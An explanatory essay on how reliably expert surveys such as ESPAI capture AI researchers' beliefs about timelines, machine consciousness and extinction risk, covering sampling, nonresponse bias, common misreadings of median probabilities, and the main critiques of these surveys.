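# How reliably surveys capture what AI researchers believe about machine minds, timelines and catastrophic risk

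## What the surveys asked, whom, and how to read their numbers

An expert survey asks many people who know a subject well the same questions and summarizes their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Since 2016, a few results have become well known outside the field: a median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and a median 25% chance that an AI system with experiences of its own will exist by 2034. People quote these figures as what AI researchers believe. Whether that is fair depends partly on who answered which question and partly on what a phrase like "a median 5% chance" means, which even careful readers get wrong.

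Most of the famous numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The respondents have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. On timelines, some are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others are asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about when this becomes feasible, not when it is adopted. Half the respondents are given future years and supply probabilities, and the other half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years.

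ESPAI respondents assign a probability to each of five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In a separate question, they estimate how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has three versions, and each respondent sees one.

The figure about machine minds comes from a different survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues contacted a random sample from AI Impacts' list of authors, compiled for its 2023 survey, and they put the same questions to 825 US adults. By subjective experience they meant that a system has its own point of view, from which it perceives and feels things, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Because the researchers in both surveys came from the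 same list, the 2034 and 2047 figures are less independent than they look, and both exclude anyone missing from that list.

Four other surveys are useful for comparison. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in 2022 among people who work on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They asked participants for their own opinions and for guesses at how the rest of the field would answer (metapredictions). *Visions, Values, Voices* (O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025) gathered more answers than any ESPAI round, 53% more than the 2023 one according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert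 AI Panel, a standing group of experts who are regularly asked new questions.

| Survey | When people answered | Whom the team invited | Number answering | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 524 | 17% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey | May–June 2022 | Language-processing researchers, by open call | 480, of whom 327 in the target group | No fixed list; about 5% of the target group |
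| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | About 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5–24 October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 8–30 May 2024 | Random part of the ESPAI 2023 list | 582 | 6.2% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | Probably under 8% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Published 2025 | AI researchers worldwide | About 4,250 | 4% |
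| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | From 2025, repeatedly | Experts whom the institute selected | About 340 at launch | Standing panel |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the three top machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added the third, ICLR, along with two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The response rate for 2024 is an inference. AI Impacts mentions "tens of thousands" of people in connection with that round's invitations, and if that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 answers represent a response rate of less than 8%.

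### From a population to a headline

Nobody has a list of all AI researchers, the population these surveys try to describe, so a survey team has to use a list it can get, called the sampling frame. For ESPAI 2023, the frame was everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022. Such a list includes a doctoral student with one co-authored paper but leaves out an engineer who has trained large models for years without publishing. Survey methodologists call this mismatch between frame and population coverage error. Careful work at later stages can't correct it, because people missing from the list are never asked.

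Next the team has to reach the people on the list. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total, but 1,607 of the messages bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. This loss matters only if the people who couldn't be reached hold different views from the rest. They might if, for example, many had left a university for a company and let their old address lapse.

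AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find. Dreksler and colleagues drew 10,550 names at random and reached 9,407. Random selection introduces sampling error, because the result depends partly on who happens to be picked. This is the only error in these surveys that has a formula. For a share near one half, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about four percentage points either way with 582 answers, and about two with 2,778. But the formula assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of those invited, and that assumption is unjustified because people chose whether to answer.

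The 2023 invitation reached 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 answered at least one question, giving the 15% response rate in the table. Those 2,778 people are 14% of the addresses tried and about 13% of the authors on the original list. A low response rate raises the risk of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who do not. Suppose 30 of every 100 invitees are worried about AI, and the worried answer at a rate of 23% and everyone else at 11.5%. The overall response rate is then 15%, and the worried make up 46% of respondents. If both groups had answered at a rate of 15%, the overall rate would be the same, but the worried would make up 30% of respondents. The response rate therefore shows how much bias is possible, but not whether there is any.

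People can also drop out partway or skip a question. Methodologists call this item nonresponse, as opposed to unit nonresponse, where the whole person is missing. According to AI Impacts, 95% of those who began the 2023 ESPAI reached the last page, and on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some questions have far fewer answers than the survey had respondents because the team shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets it fit more questions into a short survey. Only 774 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 have an answer recorded for the FAOL question, and the three versions of the extinction question have between 655 and 1,321 each. Smaller groups increase the sampling error, so the margin is about four points with 655 answers, compared with two for the full sample.

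A respondent may misread a question, find that none of the options fits, or give different numbers for two wordings that ought to mean the same thing, which is called a framing effect. ESPAI's designers tried to catch misreadings by having test respondents think aloud while answering, and they give different wordings to random groups to show how much the wording matters. A respondent may also have had no view before being asked. An answer made up on the spot is called a non-attitude, and it looks like any other answer in the results.

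The last step is to combine thousands of answers into one number. For the date of HLMI, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The ESPAI team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averages all the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey that year was 2047. Another reasonable method could give a different year from the same answers. Headlines also tend to shorten "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". AI Impacts acknowledges that this can mislead, since some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind.

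### What a median probability is

The median is the middle answer when the respondents' probabilities are sorted from lowest to highest. At least half of the respondents gave that number or a higher one, and at least half gave that number or a lower one.

If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%. That is the middle estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, not the share of researchers who expect one. Four of the five think a catastrophe is possible, three put the chance at 5% or more, and one thinks it more likely than not. The share who "believe in" catastrophe therefore depends on the threshold chosen, and can't be read from the median.

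A report in the news outlet Decrypt turned ESPAI's median probability of 5% into "around 5%" of researchers, which suggests that only one researcher in twenty is worried. According to AI Impacts, 57.8% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, so the misreading turns a majority into a small minority. (The share is above 50% because people like round numbers. With a median of 5%, no more than half of respondents can have answered above 5%, so at least 7.8% must have answered exactly 5%.) Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is hostile to the survey but describes the median correctly, with half of respondents predicting a probability of 5 percent or more.

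*AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), a philosopher's skeptical survey of the arguments about conscious machines, makes the same mistake as some journalists. It cites the May 2024 study of 582 AI researchers as finding that "25% expected AI consciousness within ten years" and that 70% expected it by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues in fact found a median probability of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The 2034 median shows that at least half of those who answered put the chance at 25% or more. If expecting something means thinking it more likely than not, this doesn't show how many expected conscious AI by then. For 2100, at least half gave a probability of 70% or higher, so at least half expected it, but the median doesn't show how many more did. Some of the 582 didn't answer this question because they got a version that fixed the probabilities and asked for years.

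The sentence appears in the manuscript of 30 March 2026. Cambridge University Press has since published the book, as Schwitzgebel's newsletter announced. The mistake is easy to make because readers are used to opinion polls, where a percentage is a share of people, while the percentage here is a degree of belief.

A third mistake is to confuse the median with the mean, the ordinary average. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% from the extinction question a mean, but it is the median. The mean was 16.2% when the question set no time limit and 14.4% when it asked about the next hundred years, while the median was 5% both times. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot and barely change the median. The five imaginary researchers have a mean of 17.2%, most of which comes from the one who said 60%. The median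 is the better choice for someone who suspects that the high answers are careless, and the mean is better for someone who takes every respondent to be equally likely to be right and needs a single probability to act on.

The medians for a set of outcomes also need not add up to 100%. In 2023, the medians for the five outcomes of HLMI were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to 75%, while the means add up to 100%. There may be no "median researcher" who holds all five median views. A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. It would be 25% if everybody said 25%, and also if nearly half said 0%, nearly half said 90%, and one person in the middle said 25%. The answers behind the 2034 figure are closer to the second case than one might guess, with a mean of 34% and a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of almost 32 points.

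### What people said, what they believe, and whether it is true

Even a median that is calculated and read correctly only summarizes the answers people entered in a form. It doesn't establish whether they believe those answers or whether the answers are true.

A question's format can make people's answers differ from their beliefs. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, with no option to answer "never". Respondents who were convinced that no machine will ever feel anything had to enter a year anyway or leave the question blank. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that people who have thought little about the subject may not give stable answers, a problem known as non-attitudes. A respondent might honestly answer 25% one day and 5% another because they have no settled belief for the survey to measure.

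A survey can accurately measure a belief that is wrong. An accurate poll of American geologists in 1930 would have found that most rejected continental drift. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting, and they warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. Dreksler and colleagues consider the forecasts they collected more useful for understanding present attitudes than for predicting technology. A wrong forecast therefore doesn't prove that the survey was bad. If HLMI arrives long before 2047, or never, the 2023 respondents may still have reported exactly what they thought in October 2023.

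Researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues think affect how they receive a survey. An AI researcher who reads that the median colleague gives catastrophe a 5% chance may reply that nobody in their lab thinks that. This could be true of the lab, but people tend to associate with others like themselves (homophily), so a researcher's friends and co-authors are a poor sample of the field. Researchers may also show false consensus, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. The group's average guess about itself can still be quite accurate, because overestimates by worried researchers of how many colleagues share their worry can offset underestimates by unworried ones. In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, the members of a group misjudge on average what the group believes, as when everyone in a seminar privately doubts the speaker and takes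 the others' silence for agreement.

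## Four views of what the survey numbers show

Four views of these surveys recur in print. Some people think the headline findings hold up, while others think the choice of questions and respondents skews them. A third group denies that anyone has a basis for giving such numbers. A fourth values surveys, despite their faults, as a check on the impressions of the field that people pick up from talk, which this group considers worse. Much of the disagreement arises because people answer one of these views with an argument against another.

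### The headline holds

Katja Grace defends the survey numbers as evidence that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity. People had often assumed or said that nobody in the field did, which, if true, would give the public a good reason to relax. Most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", she said in a remark quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). Grace and colleagues conclude that the concern is "not limited to a small number of experts". She doesn't defend the exact figures. Writing for AI Impacts in October 2025, she called them rough estimates and thought the right response to them was often urgent, more careful study of the issues rather than action on the numbers themselves.

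The 2023 ESPAI found more than enough worried researchers to refute the idea that nobody is worried. About 1,560 published authors gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI a probability of at least 5%. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, that is 8.5% of the authors the team reached. The stronger claim, that the typical researcher gives such outcomes a probability of about 5%, is less secure because it assumes that people who didn't respond think roughly like those who did.

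Many optimists shared the worry. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Optimists therefore made up more than half of the respondents who gave 5% or more.

Grace told IT Brew (2024) that researchers' guesses are worth hearing because researchers are relatively informed and are more responsible than most people for what happens. The second reason would hold even if they were poor forecasters, since it matters whether people think what they are building is dangerous.

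Grace also suggests testing her view by paying some invitees much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether the extra people who then answer are less worried. If most of them gave answers near zero, "widely held" would no longer be justified. The claim would also be in doubt if rewording the question without changing its meaning moved most people's answers from 5% to a tiny fraction of 1%.

### The sample and the sponsor tilt the result

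Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Scientific American counts Open Philanthropy among several backers of AI Impacts that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Critics suspect that having backers who worry about extinction leads the team to focus its surveys on it, and that the questions encourage respondents to take the idea seriously, though they don't accuse anyone of faking answers.

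Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them require respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, so almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. He is right about the question on the five long-run outcomes. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance if it does, puts the risk of such outcomes from HLMI at 2.5%, and headlines leave out the condition. But the separate extinction question contains no such assumption, and the medians for its three versions were still 5% or 10%.

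Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, and he thinks such vague notions obscure more urgent problems. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In June and July 2024, this team, based at University College London, asked respondents the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk came up in 3% of answers, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

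That 3% contradicts ESPAI's extinction figure less than it seems to, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. Of the eleven scenarios they were shown in 2023, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, while 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The critics' main concerns therefore ranked highest in ESPAI too, although headlines focused on the extinction figure.

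Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects to the sample. ESPAI leaves out FAccT and AIES, which she calls the top venues for AI and ethics. She also received an invitation and ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that the people who answer have less email or are keen to make their voices heard, which would make them more junior. Both complaints lead to predictions. For the missing venues to matter, their authors must think differently from the rest and also be numerous enough to move a median taken over thousands of people. If juniority matters, senior and junior respondents should disagree, and Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability of extremely bad outcomes. (The senior people who answered may still differ from senior people who, like Mitchell, did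 not.)

Grace replies to concerns about the funding that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money pays respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias only to become obliged to reintroduce it. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

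These are good answers to a charge of bending the results, but they don't address the complaint of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, that effective altruism is setting the agenda. Honest researchers still tend to study what they can get funding to study. Grace replies that there should be "at least one survey" on whether researchers see an existential risk, without excluding other topics. This seems fair, provided nobody treats that survey as a complete account of what researchers think.

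A team without these ties would refute the critics if it got the same medians using its own wording and a broader list of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues were independent and used a broader list, but they didn't ask for probabilities, so their results can't settle the dispute.

### The numbers are hunches

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody, expert or otherwise, has good grounds for a probability of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic, and that all three fail here. They would therefore object to the survey result even if the sample were perfect.

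No past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe for forecasters to estimate its probability by counting cases, as insurers do with drivers. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution contain no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters cannot derive the probability from a model either, because the danger depends on technological progress and governance, and nobody has a model of those comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

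Narayanan and Kapoor object to the remaining option, trusting forecasters with a good record, because mistakes about rare events barely affect forecasters' scores. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below a floor ε. Their forecasts differ only for the fraction ε of events with true probabilities below the floor, and only slightly for those. The better forecaster's average lead is therefore of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Chance variation in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N), so the lead is detectable only when N is of order 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, respectively. With a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts or a trillion.

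These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though nobody is likely to have made that many either.

Collecting more opinions helps only if people err in different directions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they do, because the belief that AI can change the world helps draw people into the field, where colleagues reinforce it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls a probability of extinction "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks that combining hunches just produces another hunch. The wide disagreement between groups is another reason for doubt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38%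 among superforecasters (people with training and a strong record in forecasting), even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more willing to trust forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check them, but only if the milestone is clear. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on exams. ESPAI's definition of HLMI is demanding enough to matter, but its "every task" requirement would be very hard to check.

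The two sides disagree less about accuracy than their tone suggests. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents' answers vary too widely for many of them to be near the truth, and say only that averages of noisy guesses have sometimes been fairly accurate in other fields. Their main dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is over what to do with the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore aggregated surveys, and put the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict people's freedom because of such a figure. Grace replies that every policy, including rushing ahead, relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones, which seems right, since an estimate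 of 0.01% would have no more basis than one of 5%.

None of this shows that respondents lack beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the tournament's estimates mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI", which is close to what a survey of belief tries to measure. Their point about who enters the field also concerns the accuracy of the estimates. If enthusiasm for AI's power draws worried people into AI research, then AI researchers are more worried than other people, and a good survey should show that.

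Dietterich's doubt is harder to classify. He doesn't think most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, but a careless answer can reflect a settled attitude or no real attitude. Researchers can find out which by asking the same people again a few weeks later, or by rewording the question, and seeing whether the answers stay the same. Judging whether the answers are accurate requires a different test, such as a proven model or a scored record on closely related questions.

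A single probability can also fail to express a respondent's settled belief. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the chance of a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 that a star will come up, though as many as four sides could have one. Lohn suggests splitting an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. A respondent at 0.05, 0.95 and 0 is sure that the risk is small. Another at 0.001, 0.019 and 0.98 knows almost nothing, but both would answer 5% because their evidence is split in the same ratio.

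This ambiguity came up in public in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab may use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

### Public talk misleads more than surveys do

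The NLP Community Metasurvey had little to do with forecasting and asked researchers to predict their colleagues' answers, so as to expose mistaken beliefs about what the field thinks. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) explain in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that researchers learn their field's views from invited talks, panels and social media. People choose whom to listen to there, often people like themselves, and voices that are already prominent or controversial get more attention. Mistakes about colleagues' views then waste effort, because researchers may defend a position that nearly everyone accepts or rest an argument on a premise that many colleagues reject. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field, but they guessed almost exactly how many considered artificial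 general intelligence an important concern.

This argument is about misperception, which biased channels can cause even in a field where everyone says what they think. Whether researchers also hold views they don't voice is a separate question, and showing that they do would require comparing people's anonymous answers with what the same people say in public.

Some researchers think public talk has misrepresented their field's views on extinction, but they disagree about the direction. Grace thinks it made researchers sound less worried than they were. O'Donovan and colleagues think a few powerful voices have made extinction sound far more central to researchers' concerns than it is. Both could be right, because Grace's claim is about whether researchers consider a catastrophe possible and theirs is about what worries researchers most. Karanam, writing for the London team in *Are AI researchers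 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers were valuable for showing how researchers perceived risk at the time, not for their predictive power.

Surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than public discussion only if they avoid its biases. Michael and colleagues recruited partly through Twitter, where 37% of their respondents heard about the survey, and they think this probably biased the results. They argue that if people in the field form their impressions on Twitter, the opinions of Twitter users are worth knowing. There would be no good reason to prefer surveys if researchers turned out to guess their colleagues' views accurately on most questions, or if survey volunteers turned out to be as unrepresentative as panel speakers.

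### Where the views meet and where they part

A person can consistently believe that extinction probabilities have no basis and that many AI researchers are seriously concerned, because the first claim is about the world and the second is about the researchers. Distrust of public talk is compatible with either claim, and O'Donovan and colleagues combine it with criticism of ESPAI's framing. The idea that most respondents had no view until they saw the question is much harder to reconcile with the other views. If it is true, there is no widespread concern for Grace to report, no unvoiced opinion for a survey to uncover, and no correct median for a better sample to recover. It therefore needs its own evidence and can't rest on the argument about accuracy.

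Most of the remaining disputes are factual. Mitchell and AI Impacts disagree about who should be surveyed and whether respondents resemble nonrespondents. Dietterich thinks the wording promotes the worry it measures, while Grace points to similar medians from four different questions. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness suggests that respondents who give the same number may be imagining different disasters. This problem may be worse for questions about "subjective experience", because people can disagree about what counts as having it. Only surveys that ask respondents to predict their peers' answers, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, directly measure whether researchers know one another's views.

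## Who counts as an AI researcher

Survey teams have no agreed definition of an AI researcher, so each has to decide whom to invite. Some invite everyone who has recently published at certain venues. Others survey members of a professional society, pick the experts themselves, or recruit through friends, mailing lists and events. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is below 1% in some surveyed groups and 25% or more in others, and part of that gap comes from the choice of group.

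"Expert" can mean someone who builds AI or someone who has studied how AI might affect the world. Grace and colleagues use the first meaning, and they concede that such people may know little about the non-technical factors that also matter. Critics who doubt that thousands of conference authors can all be experts are using the second. But people rarely make a career of studying AI catastrophe unless they already find it plausible, so a survey limited to them would have respondents who know more about the subject but would leave out most skeptics.

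### Authors at leading venues

Selecting researchers from an author list is fairly neutral with respect to their views on extinction, because someone who publishes a paper on image recognition is included regardless of those views. Anyone can also check the selection rule and apply it again in a later year.

ESPAI recruited from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Between those surveys, its forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, after shifting by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The added venues could explain the drop on their own if researchers who published there expected much faster progress. Grace and colleagues found that opinions were similar at the original and added venues, which makes that explanation unlikely. Their comparison is less informative about other kinds of venues, because the four additions also publish mainly technical work.

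Where respondents studied made more difference to their forecasts than where they published. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in about 30 years and the second in about 74. If the share of papers by authors who studied in Asia rises, the survey's date can move earlier without anyone changing their mind. A team that invited only American academics would probably get a later date than ESPAI does.

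The absence of AI ethics venues, which Margaret Mitchell criticized, has a limited effect on the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If ethics authors made up a tenth of a longer list and all of them answered zero, that share would fall to 52%. The median would still be 5%, though the mean would fall by a tenth. To lower the median, ethics authors would have to make up more than 13% of the list, even if all of them answered zero. Adding them would probably change other results more, such as which risks respondents rank highest.

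Company staff who don't publish are a more troubling omission, because many of them work on the most capable systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The statement shows that many insiders publicly share this concern, but it can't replace a survey of them. It doesn't count employees who disagreed, and the share who signed can't be calculated without knowing how many had the chance. Author lists don't miss all the signatories, since some, such as John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, have also published a good deal.

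O'Donovan and colleagues tried to cover more employers, and Karanam reports that their respondents worked in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. Answers differed by employer on at least one question. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of those in industry would let AI companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academics agreed with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get the original creator's explicit permission. With a gap of about five points, the mix of employers would not change that result much, though the gap could be wider on questions about the companies' own conduct.

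A survey about machine minds that recruits only from a list of AI authors leaves out most of the people who study minds. Dreksler and colleagues drew their researchers from ESPAI's list, so a neuroscientist or philosopher who works on consciousness could be invited only if they had also published at an AI venue. AI authors know how the systems work, but whether such a system would feel anything also depends on what consciousness is, and researchers can publish at NeurIPS without having a view on that. The median of 25% for 2034 therefore reflects the opinion of only one of the relevant professions. Consciousness scientists might give a higher or lower number, and adjusting the AI authors' answers can't show which.

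### Society members and chosen experts

For its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people from its community. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. A society's list leaves out people who see no reason to join, and these may include young engineers and people who came to AI from other fields. AAAI is also decades older than the methods that now dominate AI, so its members may include many researchers who trained in earlier approaches and who might be more likely than others to doubt that the current one is enough.

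That can't be the whole explanation, because the NLP Community Metasurvey found in 2022 that only a minority of language-processing researchers expected scaling to solve practically any important problem in their field. The two surveys asked different questions of rather different populations, but the answers point the same way. Both surveys are also old for this subject, and neither shows what the same people would answer after the advances of 2026.

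For a 2025 report, the Pew Research Center surveyed experts living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at any of 21 AI-related conferences, including some on business, policy and ethics. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them answered. Pew's list covered more subjects than ESPAI's but only one country, so it reached some of the people Mitchell wanted to hear from but no researchers in Beijing or London. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the American public. Pew didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so this optimism doesn't contradict ESPAI's 5%, and most of ESPAI's respondents were also optimistic.

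Some teams choose experts individually for their knowledge of a particular topic. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries which AI risks deserve priority, who is most vulnerable to them, and who should be responsible for dealing with them. Specialists in AI risk are a sensible group to ask about these questions. They are a poor guide to how many AI researchers take the risks seriously, because few people who dismiss the risks would qualify for the panel. A headline that calls the panel "experts" can therefore mislead readers who take the word to mean the whole profession.

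### Friends and events

When a survey team has no list of AI researchers, it often asks people to pass an invitation on. People tend to know others like themselves, so the invitations mostly reach people similar to the first recipients.

Suppose 30% of a field is worried about AI. On average, 65% of a worried researcher's contacts are also worried, compared with 15% of an unworried researcher's contacts. The organizers of a survey start with worried friends and ask everyone to forward the invitation to two contacts chosen at random. Of the new people reached, 65% are worried in the first round, 47.5% in the second, and about 39% in the third. The excess over the true 30% halves each round, so a long chain would eventually reach a fair cross-section of the field, but most surveys don't run long chains. If the organizers stop after two rounds, then even if nobody declines to answer, 60% of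 everyone reached, including the initial friends, is worried, which is twice the share in the field.

Something similar probably affected the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. The difference may have arisen because effective altruists are unusually likely to study existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), or because they heard about the tournament through their networks. Either way, the experts weren't a random sample of people with the relevant expertise.

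An event can attract people with similar opinions even if they have never met, because they come for the same reason. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The organizers acknowledged that their sample probably leans toward people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work.

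The commenter titotal thought this caveat should also apply to the dates. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Titotal argued that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to see AI safety as pressing, so they are less likely to become leaders in it. Titotal added that people who worry about the harms AI does today, but don't expect AGI soon, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The objection seems right. It makes the attendees' agreement weak evidence, because similar beliefs helped bring them to the summit. They could still be correct, since people who have studied a danger for years may be more worried because they know more.

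Another critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, and then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. The complaint matters most for the questions on priorities, where 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a cause that some of the recommended memos had promoted. One of those involved replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that some selection is fair at an event about existential risk. This is a stronger answer to the objection about the memos than to the one about who was invited.

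The attendees also agreed closely about dates. The middle half of their answers for a 50% chance of AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the same range for the automation of all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader attributed the summit's narrower range to its definition, since "more than 90% of jobs" is easier to picture than "all" of them. Another thought the ranges differed because the surveys had asked different people. The existing data can't separate these explanations, because both the people and the definition differed between the surveys. Researchers could test the effect of the definition by giving the summit's version to a random part of ESPAI's list.

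Even within AI safety, survey results may depend heavily on who is invited to respond. Two surveys whose results appeared in 2021 went to overlapping sets of organizations. One, run by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, received 44 responses. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the future loses most of its value because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The other survey received 75 responses, with a median estimate of only 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, although its question also covered deliberate misuse and so should have produced the higher number.

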